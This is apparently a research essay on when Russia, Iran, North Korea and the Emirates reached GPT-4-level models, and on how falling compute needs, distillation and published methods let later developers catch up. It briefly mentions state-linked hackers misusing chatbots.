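There is less evidence on long tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself. In a 2026 talk published by AI Engineer, a conference series for software developers, a speaker recalled that no local model could work successfully inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, until Zhipu AI released GLM-4.5 in July 2025. That is one practitioner's experience, and it is better evidence that small models were behind the frontier of 2025 than that they were behind GPT-4. GPT-4 would very probably have failed at an hour of programming too, since METR rated it at tasks of about five minutes.

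## Russia, Iran, North Korea and the Emirates: what was built and what was downloaded

By the middle of 2024 anyone with an internet connection could download a GPT-4-level model, and by the end of that year a good laptop could run one. Building one was much harder. Among Russia, Iran, North Korea and the United Arab Emirates, only Russia has a reasonably well-documented case of a domestic developer training such a model from scratch. That was in March 2025, two years after GPT-4's release, and the evidence comes mostly from the developer itself.

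Training a model from scratch means starting with random weights. Many developers instead take weights that someone else has published and continue training them on their own text, which needs far less compute. The adapted model can be just as useful, but it doesn't show that its developer could have made the original.

### Sber's GigaChat

Sber, Russia's largest bank, is majority-owned by the state and has offered the chatbot GigaChat since 2023. *GigaChat Family* (2025), the GigaChat team's main technical account, describes the models as trained from scratch but gives full details only for GigaChat-A3B, a small open-weight model. It has 20 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for each token. Sber trained it on 9.5 trillion tokens, using about 1.9e23 FLOP, less than 1% of the central estimate for GPT-4. Sber kept its strongest model, GigaChat 2 MAX, closed.

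The table compares Sber's own results for the March 2025 versions with OpenAI's original scores for GPT-4 and the MATH score that Google used in its comparison.

| Test | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GigaChat-A3B 1.5 | GigaChat 2 Pro | GigaChat 2 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 86.4 | 65.0 | 82.1 | 86.0 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 92 | 77.4 | 95.0 | 95.6 |
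| MATH (competition problems) | 52.9 | 39.3 | 75.2 | 77.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 67.0 | 37.8 | 91.5 | 87.1 |

GigaChat 2 MAX tied with the original GPT-4 on general knowledge and was well ahead in mathematics and writing short programs, much like the Chinese models of 2024. But the GigaChat team acknowledges that outsiders cannot replicate the results for its closed models, because the training data is secret. The paper also gives no size, training compute or GPQA Diamond score for GigaChat 2 MAX.

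*MERA* (Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues, 2024) introduced a Russian-language benchmark that Russian developers often cite. Its total score, between 0 and 1, combines problem-solving tasks and exam questions but excludes the benchmark's diagnostic tests. GigaChat 2 MAX scored 0.670, ahead of GPT-4o (0.642) and just behind DeepSeek-V3 (0.677) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.682). The human baseline is 0.852. Since GPT-4o is better than the original GPT-4, this result would put GigaChat clearly past GPT-4's level in Russian.

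MERA is not independent of Sber, however. Alena Fenogenova, first author on the MERA paper, also supervised the research for the GigaChat paper. Much of GigaChat's lead over GPT-4o comes from a few tasks. On ruModAr, a set of arithmetic problems, GigaChat 2 MAX scored 0.963 and GPT-4o scored 0.729. The small GigaChat-A3B also beat GPT-4o on ruModAr, scoring 0.840, although it solved only 39% of the MATH problems. Scores on ruModAr probably depend more on familiarity with the task's format than on mathematical ability. On MaMuRAMu, MERA's counterpart to MMLU, GPT-4o was slightly ahead.

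March 2025 is still the best date for a Russian GPT-4-level model, because the English test results agree with those from MERA. Sber may have reached that level a few months earlier. *T-pro-it-1.0*, the documentation for a model from Sber's Russian rival T-Bank, lists an older GigaChat Max at 0.588 on MERA, slightly above Llama 3.3 70B at 0.567. Llama 3.3 70B beat the original GPT-4 on several English tests. But this is weak evidence for an earlier date, because a model built for Russian has an advantage on a Russian benchmark.

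Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a gloomier conclusion from the GigaChat paper. He wrote in *Import AI 417* that if GigaChat represents Russian AI in general, Russia will not be competitive at the frontier and will struggle even with small open-weight models (Clark, 2025). He was comparing GigaChat with the frontier of 2025, so Sber could still have matched a model from 2023. The GigaChat paper itself says that its models lacked the advanced reasoning of DeepSeek's R1.

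### Copying a design without copying the weights

In November 2025 Sber published the weights of a much larger model, GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (Business Report, *Europe's largest open-source AI release*, 2025). Sber's documentation, *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (702B-A36B)*, calls the design "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but says Sber trained the model from scratch on its own collection of text. The model has 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active on each token, compared with 671 billion and 37 billion for DeepSeek-V3. Sber also adopted V3's compressed attention memory and its method of predicting more than one token ahead.

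According to SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, a software listing, the training text came to 14 trillion tokens. That gives a compute estimate almost equal to DeepSeek-V3's 3.3e24 FLOP:

6 × 36 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 3.0e24 FLOP

At the speed DeepSeek achieved, this would take about 2.4 million chip-hours on H800s, or seven weeks on 2,048 of them. It is unclear which chips Sber used.

GigaChat 3 differs in size from DeepSeek-V3, so it cannot simply be the same model under a new name. But Sber did not have to discover which design would work, because DeepSeek had published it eleven months earlier. Sber's small model had also drawn on foreign papers. The GigaChat team credits DeepSeek with the idea of using many small experts, Microsoft's Phi-4 with evidence that synthetic text helps, and Meta's Llama 3 with a way to improve the recall of rare facts.

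The follow-up, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, kept the same size and main components. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* is smaller, with 432 billion parameters, and uses Sber's own attention design, which needs about a quarter of the memory per token. Sber also published checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Outsiders can use them to check how the model developed, so the claim of independent training is easier to test than it was for the closed GigaChat 2 MAX.

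Sber lists the larger model, GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, at 0.683 on MERA, only slightly above GigaChat 2 MAX at 0.663. The score for GigaChat 2 MAX was slightly higher in the earlier paper.

### Yandex and T-Bank

Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, published YaLM-100B, a language model with 100 billion parameters, before ChatGPT appeared. It introduced YandexGPT in May 2023 and had reached the fourth generation by October 2024, according to systems-analysis.ru's *YandexGPT (language model)*. Yandex advertised YandexGPT 4 as better at reasoning than its predecessors and able to handle about 60 pages of text, but a comparison with the company's own older models doesn't show when it reached GPT-4's level.

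Later claims did name OpenAI models. LLM Reference, an online catalogue, gives the figures for YandexGPT 5 Pro, and Astana Hub, a Kazakh technology site, gives those for version 5.1. *Yandex challenges GPT* (www1.ru, 2026) covers the model Alice AI LLM Flash.

| Model | Date | Yandex's claim | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT 5 Pro | early 2025 | Better than GPT-4o in 54% of cases | unclear |
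| YandexGPT 5.1 Pro | August 2025 | Better than GPT-4.1 in 56% of cases | unclear |
| Alice AI LLM | October 2025 | – | open weights, original model unnamed |
| Alice AI LLM Flash | May 2026 | Better than GPT-5.4 mini in 56% of cases | unclear |
| Alice AI Foundation LLM | September 2026 | Ahead of some DeepSeek and Nemotron models in programming and mathematics | from scratch |

If the first row is accurate, Yandex had passed the original GPT-4 by early 2025. These are the company's own comparisons, though, and the results depend heavily on the choice of requests. Yandex reported that Flash beat GPT-5.4 mini in 73% of dialogues, compared with 56% overall. A company that tests on the Russian business documents its customers send can build a model that outperforms rivals on those documents but falls behind them on other work.

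The last column is harder to fill in. LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex* states that Yandex started Alice AI LLM from open-source weights and then put it through full pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. Sber's GigaChat team complained that Yandex had not been open about the methods or design of its YandexGPT models. Sber competes with Yandex, but the complaint seems fair, so a good score for YandexGPT 5 Pro would not show that Yandex could train such a model alone.

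Yandex built Alice AI Foundation LLM without initialising it from anyone else's weights, according to Darth Sahara's *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля* (2026). The model has 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and Yandex trained it on 18 trillion tokens, according to Sputnik's *俄Yandex互联网公司开发出大语言模型Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026). That comes to about 3.2e23 FLOP of training compute, or 1.5% of the estimate for GPT-4.

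Yandex released an experimental base model without the later training that would make it an assistant. Открытые системы's *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель* (2026) describes it as free for commercial use and as a trial for a future reasoning model. It probably matches the original GPT-4 in programming and mathematics, given its claimed lead over newer open models. Its general ability is less certain because it has so few active parameters and no independent score.

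T-Bank openly took the cheaper route, adapting Qwen for its first large model in December 2024. The bank's figures show how much adaptation can improve a model, and in which areas.

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B | T-pro-it-1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| MERA | 0.578 | 0.629 |
| Mathematics in Russian (ruMATH) | 0.727 | 0.776 |
| Programming tasks in Russian (ruMBPP) | 0.825 | 0.805 |
| Open-ended requests in Russian (Arena-Hard-Ru) | 74.5 | 90.2 |

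T-pro-it-1.0 came close to GPT-4o's MERA score three months before GigaChat 2 MAX overtook it. Most of T-pro's ability came from Qwen. Its largest gain over Qwen was on open-ended requests, where fluent Russian matters most, while its programming was slightly worse.

The successor starts from Qwen3-32B, according to *T-pro-it-2.0*, and one stage of its further training used 40 billion tokens. That stage took about 7.7e21 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of GPT-4's estimated compute. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), the paper on this model, divides Russian development into the same two approaches, training on mainly Russian text and adapting multilingual models. It says early versions of YandexGPT and GigaChat were behind Qwen and Llama.

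Russian businesses use foreign models heavily even where domestic ones are available. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that on Yandex's own cloud platform in the first half of 2026, Yandex's models processed 54% of the tokens, Qwen 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 7.5%. Yandex can run all three foreign models on its own servers because their weights are public.

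### Iran's national platform

Iran presented a prototype of a national AI platform on 15 March 2025. Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) reports that Sharif University of Technology helped develop it and that it was designed to keep working when the internet is cut off. Work had begun only in October 2024, leaving very little time to assemble a team, collect text and train a large model.

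Officials described the approach as adapting successful global models to local needs, according to CISTC's *Iran to launch open-source AI platform with government support*, a page from an Iranian government centre for scientific cooperation. Hamidreza Rabiei, who led the project, stressed its independence. Biometric Update's *Iran rolls out AI platform prototype amid facial recognition surveillance accusations* quotes him as saying that the platform uses no API from any foreign provider. Both accounts can be true, because a platform that runs downloaded weights on Iranian servers uses no foreign service, even though its language model may be entirely foreign.

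The officials did not name the underlying models. They had a graphics-chip cluster of unknown size and planned a test version for September 2025 and a final release for March 2026. CISTC's *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform* also mentions a large open-source Persian language model, but only as a plan. Without a published size, compute figure or test score, there is no basis for saying Iran has its own GPT-4-level model. The prototype is better evidence that Iran can host and adapt such models than that it can build them.

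Iranian groups had used foreign services before that. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft said they had shut down accounts belonging to hacking groups linked to Iran, Russia, North Korea and China. The groups had mostly used them to look up public information, translate text, and write or correct simple code. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian state-backed hackers were the heaviest users of its Gemini models among the government-linked groups it tracked. These reports cover only the accounts the companies found, and they don't show how often the users had a GPT-4-level model rather than a weaker free one.

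### North Korea

North Korea set up an AI research institute in 2013, according to The Jerusalem Post, and its researchers have published on practical subjects such as judging whether people were wearing masks properly during the COVID-19 pandemic. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) describes new laws and university programmes to promote AI, but says it is uncertain how much expertise and technology the country gets from abroad. A 2016 United Nations resolution prohibits scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea.

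None of this amounts to a large language model. NK Insider's *North Korea isn't building the next ChatGPT. It's building something else* argues that the government sees AI mainly as a tool for national development and is not trying to produce a rival chatbot. The article relies on official speeches and state media, which would be unlikely to reveal a secret programme, but its argument fits the research that North Koreans have published.

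North Korean researchers studied GPT-4. According to The Asia Business Daily, state media in February 2025 showed work at an AI institute of Kim Il Sung University, including a document about writing essays with GPT-4. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the material explained how ChatGPT generates text, but said it was unclear whether the researchers could use the service directly. They could have learned everything in the material from foreign publications.

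The evidence from hacking is stronger. South Korea's intelligence service said in early 2024 that North Korean hackers had used generative AI to look for targets and technical knowledge, though apparently not yet in attacks. In September 2025 the South Korean security company Genians described a suspected North Korean group that had used ChatGPT to help forge a military identity card for a deceptive email (Bloomberg Government, *North Korean Hackers Used ChatGPT to Help Forge Deepfake ID*, 2025). Experts quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* say North Korea also uses generative AI to train hackers.

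OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, but some North Koreans evidently get around the block. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI describes banning a group of accounts whose Korean-speaking users had sought help with malicious software. Their working hours matched the time zones of Korea and China, so some of them may have worked from China. The activity resembled that of known North Korean groups, but OpenAI could not confirm who was responsible. Evidence of this kind is generally weak on attribution, because anyone who gets around a national block has to hide their location.

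Threat reports also miss downloaded models, so they will capture less and less of what such groups do as those models improve.

### Falcon and the Emirates

The Emirates had money, access to American chips and a small pool of local researchers. In September 2023, six months after GPT-4, the government-backed Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-180B for download. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) called it one of the three best language models in the world, alongside GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large.

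The institute trained Falcon on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon's cloud service. The model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8e24 FLOP. Almazrouei and colleagues report the equivalent figure of 43,500 petaflop-days. This compute is 18% of the central estimate for GPT-4, or between 9% and 46% across Epoch AI's whole interval.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Falcon-180B | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
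|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.0 | 70.6 | 86.5 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 85.5 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| Winogrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 81.6 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 85.2 | 87.8 | 96.3 |

Falcon was a GPT-3.5-level model with a few better results. It nearly matched GPT-4 on Winogrande, but its MMLU score was only 4% of the way from GPT-3.5's to GPT-4's. The ARC scores are not strictly comparable, because Falcon's prompt included two solved examples and GPT-4's included 25. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) overstates Falcon's results by describing them as comparable to GPT-4's.

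Less than a year after Falcon, DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2-72B reached GPT-4's level with less compute than Falcon had used. The Emirates could buy enough compute in 2023, but the methods needed to match GPT-4 with it were not yet widely known. A shortage of experienced researchers may have contributed, though Meta's Llama 2, released the same summer, was also far behind GPT-4. The institute had started training the Falcon models in December 2022, before GPT-4's release, so it could not have planned them as a response.

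The institute has since released more Falcon models, and one of them may have matched the original GPT-4, but the 2023 results do not show when that would have happened. Epoch AI's mid-2025 count of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP included one from Saudi Arabia but none from the Emirates, Russia, Iran or North Korea. By then, however, developers could match GPT-4 with less compute than that.

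### Secret models and the dates

Published evidence cannot rule out a secret military model in any of these countries. By the end of 2024, training a GPT-4-level model required only modest hardware. Microsoft trained Phi-4 with 8.4e23 FLOP, which 256 H800 chips could complete in less than four months at the per-chip speed achieved in training DeepSeek-V3. A cluster of that size would be easy to hide, and smugglers could plausibly supply it.

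A military laboratory would have had little reason to train such a model in secret, because from 2024 it could download a GPT-4-level model, remove its safeguards and train it further on secret documents without sending anything abroad. Researchers linked to the Chinese army had done something similar with an old version of Llama, even though China had capable developers of its own. Secret adaptation is therefore much more likely than secret training from scratch, and even harder to detect.

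For foreign services, the table gives the date of the first use that the companies or governments made public, except in the Emirates, where access was open. Use in the other three countries probably began earlier. For downloads, the table gives the date the files became available, since nobody has documented when each country first obtained them.

| Country | GPT-4-level model trained from scratch | Adapted from foreign weights | Use of foreign services | Download possible |
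|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | March 2025 (GigaChat 2 MAX, on Sber's own tests), a lag of 24 months | December 2024 (T-pro-it-1.0) | by February 2024 | April to July 2024 |
| Iran | none known | possibly March 2025 (national platform, models unnamed) | by February 2024 | April to July 2024 |
| North Korea | none known | none known | by early 2024 | April to July 2024 |
| Emirates | not Falcon-180B (September 2023); later models uncertain | not established | from March 2023 | April to July 2024 |

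## Why later developers needed less than OpenAI did

Falcon-180B and DeepSeek-V3 used almost the same amount of computing power for training, but DeepSeek-V3, released fifteen months later, was far more capable.

Later developers needed less money, fewer computing operations and fewer failed attempts than OpenAI did. Cheaper chips lowered the price of each operation. Better methods, cleaner data and training on stronger models' answers reduced the number of operations. Published papers, experienced staff and the knowledge that GPT-4 existed let developers skip some experiments, which are not counted in the cost of a final training run.

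### Cheaper chips

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run growth in compute per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a dollar would buy about twice as much compute after the 21 months between GPT-4 and DeepSeek's V3, while the central estimate of GPT-4's compute is 6.4 times what DeepSeek used.

Training costs also fell, and cheaper chips seem to be the smaller cause. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a press report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million. Renting its estimated compute at late-2024 prices would have cost roughly $30 million, and DeepSeek-V3's final run cost $5.6 million. On those figures the cost fell 18-fold, with a factor of about 3 from cheaper computing and more than 5 from needing less of it. The split is rough, because the $100 million may cover more than the final run.

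### How capabilities spread while the leader stays ahead

Pilz and colleagues combine the two savings in a simple model. Spending buys compute at a rate set by the hardware, and the training method turns that compute into performance:

performance = f_method(compute) = f_method(f_hardware(spending))

Both functions rise over time, so the curve of performance against spending moves up and to the left. A given level of performance then requires less spending, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given level of spending also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Both effects describe the same shift of the curve, the first measured horizontally and the second vertically.

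Suppose efficiency triples every year, developer A always spends 100 units on compute, and developer B always spends 10. A needs its whole budget to reach some capability today. B can reach it once efficiency has risen tenfold, which takes 2.1 years. By then A's 100 units are equivalent to 1,000 today, so A can do things that B can't. The old capability has spread, but A still has ten times as much effective compute as B. *From AGI to ASI* puts the growth of investment in AI hardware at 2.5-fold a year. If A had also raised its spending at that rate while B's stayed the same, A would have nearly seventy times as much effective compute as B.

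Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* calls the interval before others catch up a "critical period", in which governments and developers can prepare defences. For GPT-4, it lasted eleven months if counted until the first rivals built an equal model, or fourteen if counted until the first Chinese developers did.

The leader's advantage shrinks when further improvement is no longer possible or useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget barely improves them, and small developers have caught up. Steeply diminishing returns also shrink the advantage. A leader can also lose its advantage by publishing its weights or through theft. Secret methods, custom chips and faster-growing budgets help a leader keep or extend its advantage.

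OpenAI's lead shrank in 2024 without any such ceiling. Its best model gained only six points on the ECI between March 2023 and May 2024, so for more than a year the performance effect barely raised the top score, while the access effect continued to help developers further behind. OpenAI then pulled ahead again with o1, so performance had not reached a true limit. Easy tests can make a lead harder to see. GPT-4 had already scored 86% on MMLU, so a much better model could gain only a few points, and weaker models seemed to be right behind it.

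### How much less compute each year

If models become three times as efficient to train each year, a developer needs a third as much training compute to reach the same level a year later. The standard reference for this rate is Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of about 3, drawn from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still relies on it, along with a similar figure based on the falling price of running open models.

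Newer work disagrees, mostly upwards. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* arrives at 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI-safety group, gives 16 or 60, depending on how one averages. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, settles on 10 as a best guess. Two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology get lower numbers: Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*

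| Source | Basis | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | language models of 2012–2023, first stage of training only | 3 | 1.5–64, on updated data |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | frontier models, without distilled ones | 6 | 1–50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments, extrapolated to 2012–2023 | 2.1 | – |
| MIRI | cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2–200 around an overall guess of 20 |
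| Mertens and colleagues | methods shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | about 3.5 | – |
| Epoch AI | judgement, all stages of training | 10 | 2–50 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | price of running open models, without hardware gains | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 |

Mertens and colleagues report a 7.5-fold gain between their first and last periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain is equivalent to 3.5-fold per year.

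The ranges are wide because the data are thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models capability as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model improves with more compute, and b measures the quality of the method. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that share one recipe, and only twelve Llama models qualified. Their average k is 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain is a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Using k from the Llama 2 models alone gives a factor of 4, and using k from Llama 3.1 gives 20.

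MIRI uses a more direct method. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through them. Its results are also the most relevant to who could match GPT-4, because four of the levels start at GPT-4's release. The training compute needed to reach three of those levels fell 9- to 16-fold a year. For the fourth, it fell 70-fold a year, but that line is based on only three models.

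At higher scores on the index, one line gives a yearly gain of 2× and another nearly 30,000×. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic took such results as proof that the method is unreliable. The critic also objected that the data included wasteful models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which would make any successor look efficient. Rerunning the analysis without those two models lowered the higher estimate from 57× to 44× and left the lower one at 16×, and the critic withdrew that point. Two other objections stand. Later models are more likely to be tuned to the tests, and many of them reason at length before answering, which moves part of the computation from training to use. The critic still agreed that a yearly gain of 3× is too low an estimate for developers who are catching up.

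Much of the disagreement comes from that last distinction. A follower can use stronger models' outputs and knows which goals are achievable, so it should reduce its compute needs faster than a leader. MIRI counts those savings, while the main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone* excludes distilled models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60.

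### Whether large developers gain more

Ho and colleagues' data imply that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular changes and measured the compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most single changes cut compute by less than a factor of 2. All of them together cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate savings. The combination included the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

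The group then repeated the comparison at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. If that trend holds up to 1.3e22 FLOP, switching to the Transformer reduces the compute needed 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training text reduces it another 3.7-fold, and all other changes another 2.6-fold. The combined reduction is about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year over eleven years.

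If this is right, rich developers gain far more from a new idea than poor developers do. At 1e16 FLOP, a decade of better methods may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the improvement in chips over the same period. A small laboratory might also overlook a good idea, because the benefit would be hard to see at the scales it can test.

The experiments used models of no more than 29 million parameters, so the conclusion relies on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. It also explains little about GPT-4's followers, because both of the large efficiency gains come from changes that were public by 2022. Gundlach and colleagues credit a mixture of experts with a constant factor of 2 over an ordinary Transformer. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach later put the gain at only 1.6-fold a year when model size and data stay fixed.

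Better training data probably explains much of the difference. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although their designs are not that different. Developers have meanwhile replaced raw web pages with filtered and machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about. Alibaba's experience with Qwen2 and Microsoft's with Phi-4 fit this explanation well.

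Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models and separated the effects of compute, release period and developer on MMLU-Pro scores. For the best models, compute explains 80% to 90% of performance. Method matters much more below the frontier, where the compute large developers needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold within about two years. This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because a leader may gain more from each invention, but the compute behind the top-scoring models grew nearly 5,000-fold, which far outweighs any gain from methods.

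DeepSeek does not stand out in this analysis. Compared with small developers, it got 2.3 times as much from its compute, and Microsoft got 60 times as much. Much of Microsoft's advantage probably comes from training its Phi models on machine-written text.

### From a yearly gain to a lag

If the compute needed for a given level falls by a factor g every year, a model that took compute C₀ will take C₀/gᵗ after t years. A follower with compute C catches up when C = C₀/gᵗ, so C₀/C = gᵗ. Taking logarithms gives

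years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly gain)

If training becomes 3 times as efficient each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute needs 2.1 years to match the leader's model. If it becomes 10 times as efficient each year, the developer needs one year, and at 60 times, less than seven months.

The same formula can be used to calculate the yearly efficiency gain implied by an actual model. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used 6.4 times less compute, which implies a gain of 2.9 times per year (6.4^(12/21)). DeepSeek-V2 came out after 14 months and used 21 times less, which implies about 14 times per year (21^(12/14)). The table also shows three other models that matched GPT-4 on several tests, and the yearly gains when counted from August 2022, when GPT-4's training ended.

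| Model | Compute ratio to GPT-4 | Months after GPT-4's release | Yearly gain from release | Yearly gain from end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.7 | 13 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 | 14 | 14 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2-72B | 7.0 | 15 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Phi-4 | 25 | 21 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.4 | 21 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

The two DeepSeek models differ so much partly because V3 was far better than GPT-4. DeepSeek could presumably have matched GPT-4 in December 2024 with much less compute than V3 used, so the estimate of 2.9 is too low. Phi-4, from the same month, was closer to GPT-4's level and gives an estimate of 6.3, though it lacked GPT-4's factual knowledge.

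For V2, by contrast, the estimated yearly gain of 14 is probably too high. V2 scored eight points below GPT-4 on MMLU, so by that measure it had not caught up. If DeepSeek-V2.5, from September 2024, counts as the first real match, the yearly gain falls to about 5.

The starting date matters more for short lags. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training in August 2022, rather than from its release, adds seven months, which lengthens V2's lag by half and V3's by a third. The ratio between the two yearly gains then drops from almost 5 to 2.6. August 2022 is arguably the fairer start, though it slightly understates the gain because the followers' training also ended some time before release.

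Uncertainty about GPT-4's compute can't explain the disagreement, because changing the estimate moves both results in the same direction. The results would be 1.7 for V3 and 6 for V2 at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, and 4.4 and 26 at the top. Ordinary variation between models could better explain it. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, a model near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much from its compute as one near the bottom.

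Such variation makes the formula useless over short intervals. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and beat it with less than a tenth of the compute. That would imply an efficiency gain of more than 300-fold a year, but the gap only reflects Meta's choice of a compute-intensive design.

The five cases lie between about 2 and 6 when counted from the end of GPT-4's training. This is the same range as in the *International AI Safety Report*. MIRI's higher figures include models from 2025, when reasoning and distillation had become common.

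### Papers, people and proof that it could be done

OpenAI published GPT-2's design, data and methods in 2019, but it published almost none of this for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues conclude that advances at the leading companies now spread mainly through employees who change jobs. The founders of Anthropic, Mistral and Inflection are examples. But later developers benefited more from open publication. Sber, for instance, built on papers from DeepSeek, Microsoft and Meta without needing anyone from those companies.

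In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Epoch AI doubts that such channels could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute, because they help the leaders too. Large companies read DeepSeek's papers and hire from smaller laboratories. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so pay draws people towards the leaders. Epoch AI had argued in an earlier essay that V3's main inventions should also improve the very largest models. Publishing them had what Pilz and colleagues call a performance effect as well as an access effect.

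Competitors also learn what is possible from a successful product. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Its clearest example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design came fairly close within seven months. Its program scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and probably used about half as much compute. Several developers likewise released reasoning models within months of o1.

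GPT-4 must have helped later developers somewhat by showing that its level of performance was possible, but nobody can measure this effect because every competitor learned of the model on the same day. Knowing that a goal is reachable removes the risk that the attempt is futile and makes a team and its investors more willing to pay for the necessary computation, but it doesn't reduce the amount needed. Later developers still have to find out what works. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

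### Training on a stronger model's answers

In the original form of distillation, a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text, so an outside developer uses a different method, also called distillation. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to predict them. This saves compute because the answers are cleaner than ordinary web text and cover the skills the developer wants.

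Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek trained several Qwen2.5 models on about 4 billion tokens of answers from its reasoning model R1.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
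| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest of these models scored about as well as the June 2023 GPT-4 on graduate-level science and far higher than the original in mathematics, but it was surely less capable overall. Distillation can pass on a narrow skill at very little cost, but smaller models retain less of the larger model's ability, even on the tests that suit them best.

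### The allegations against Chinese developers

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs", according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Just Security adds that OpenAI described DeepSeek employees finding ways around its access restrictions.

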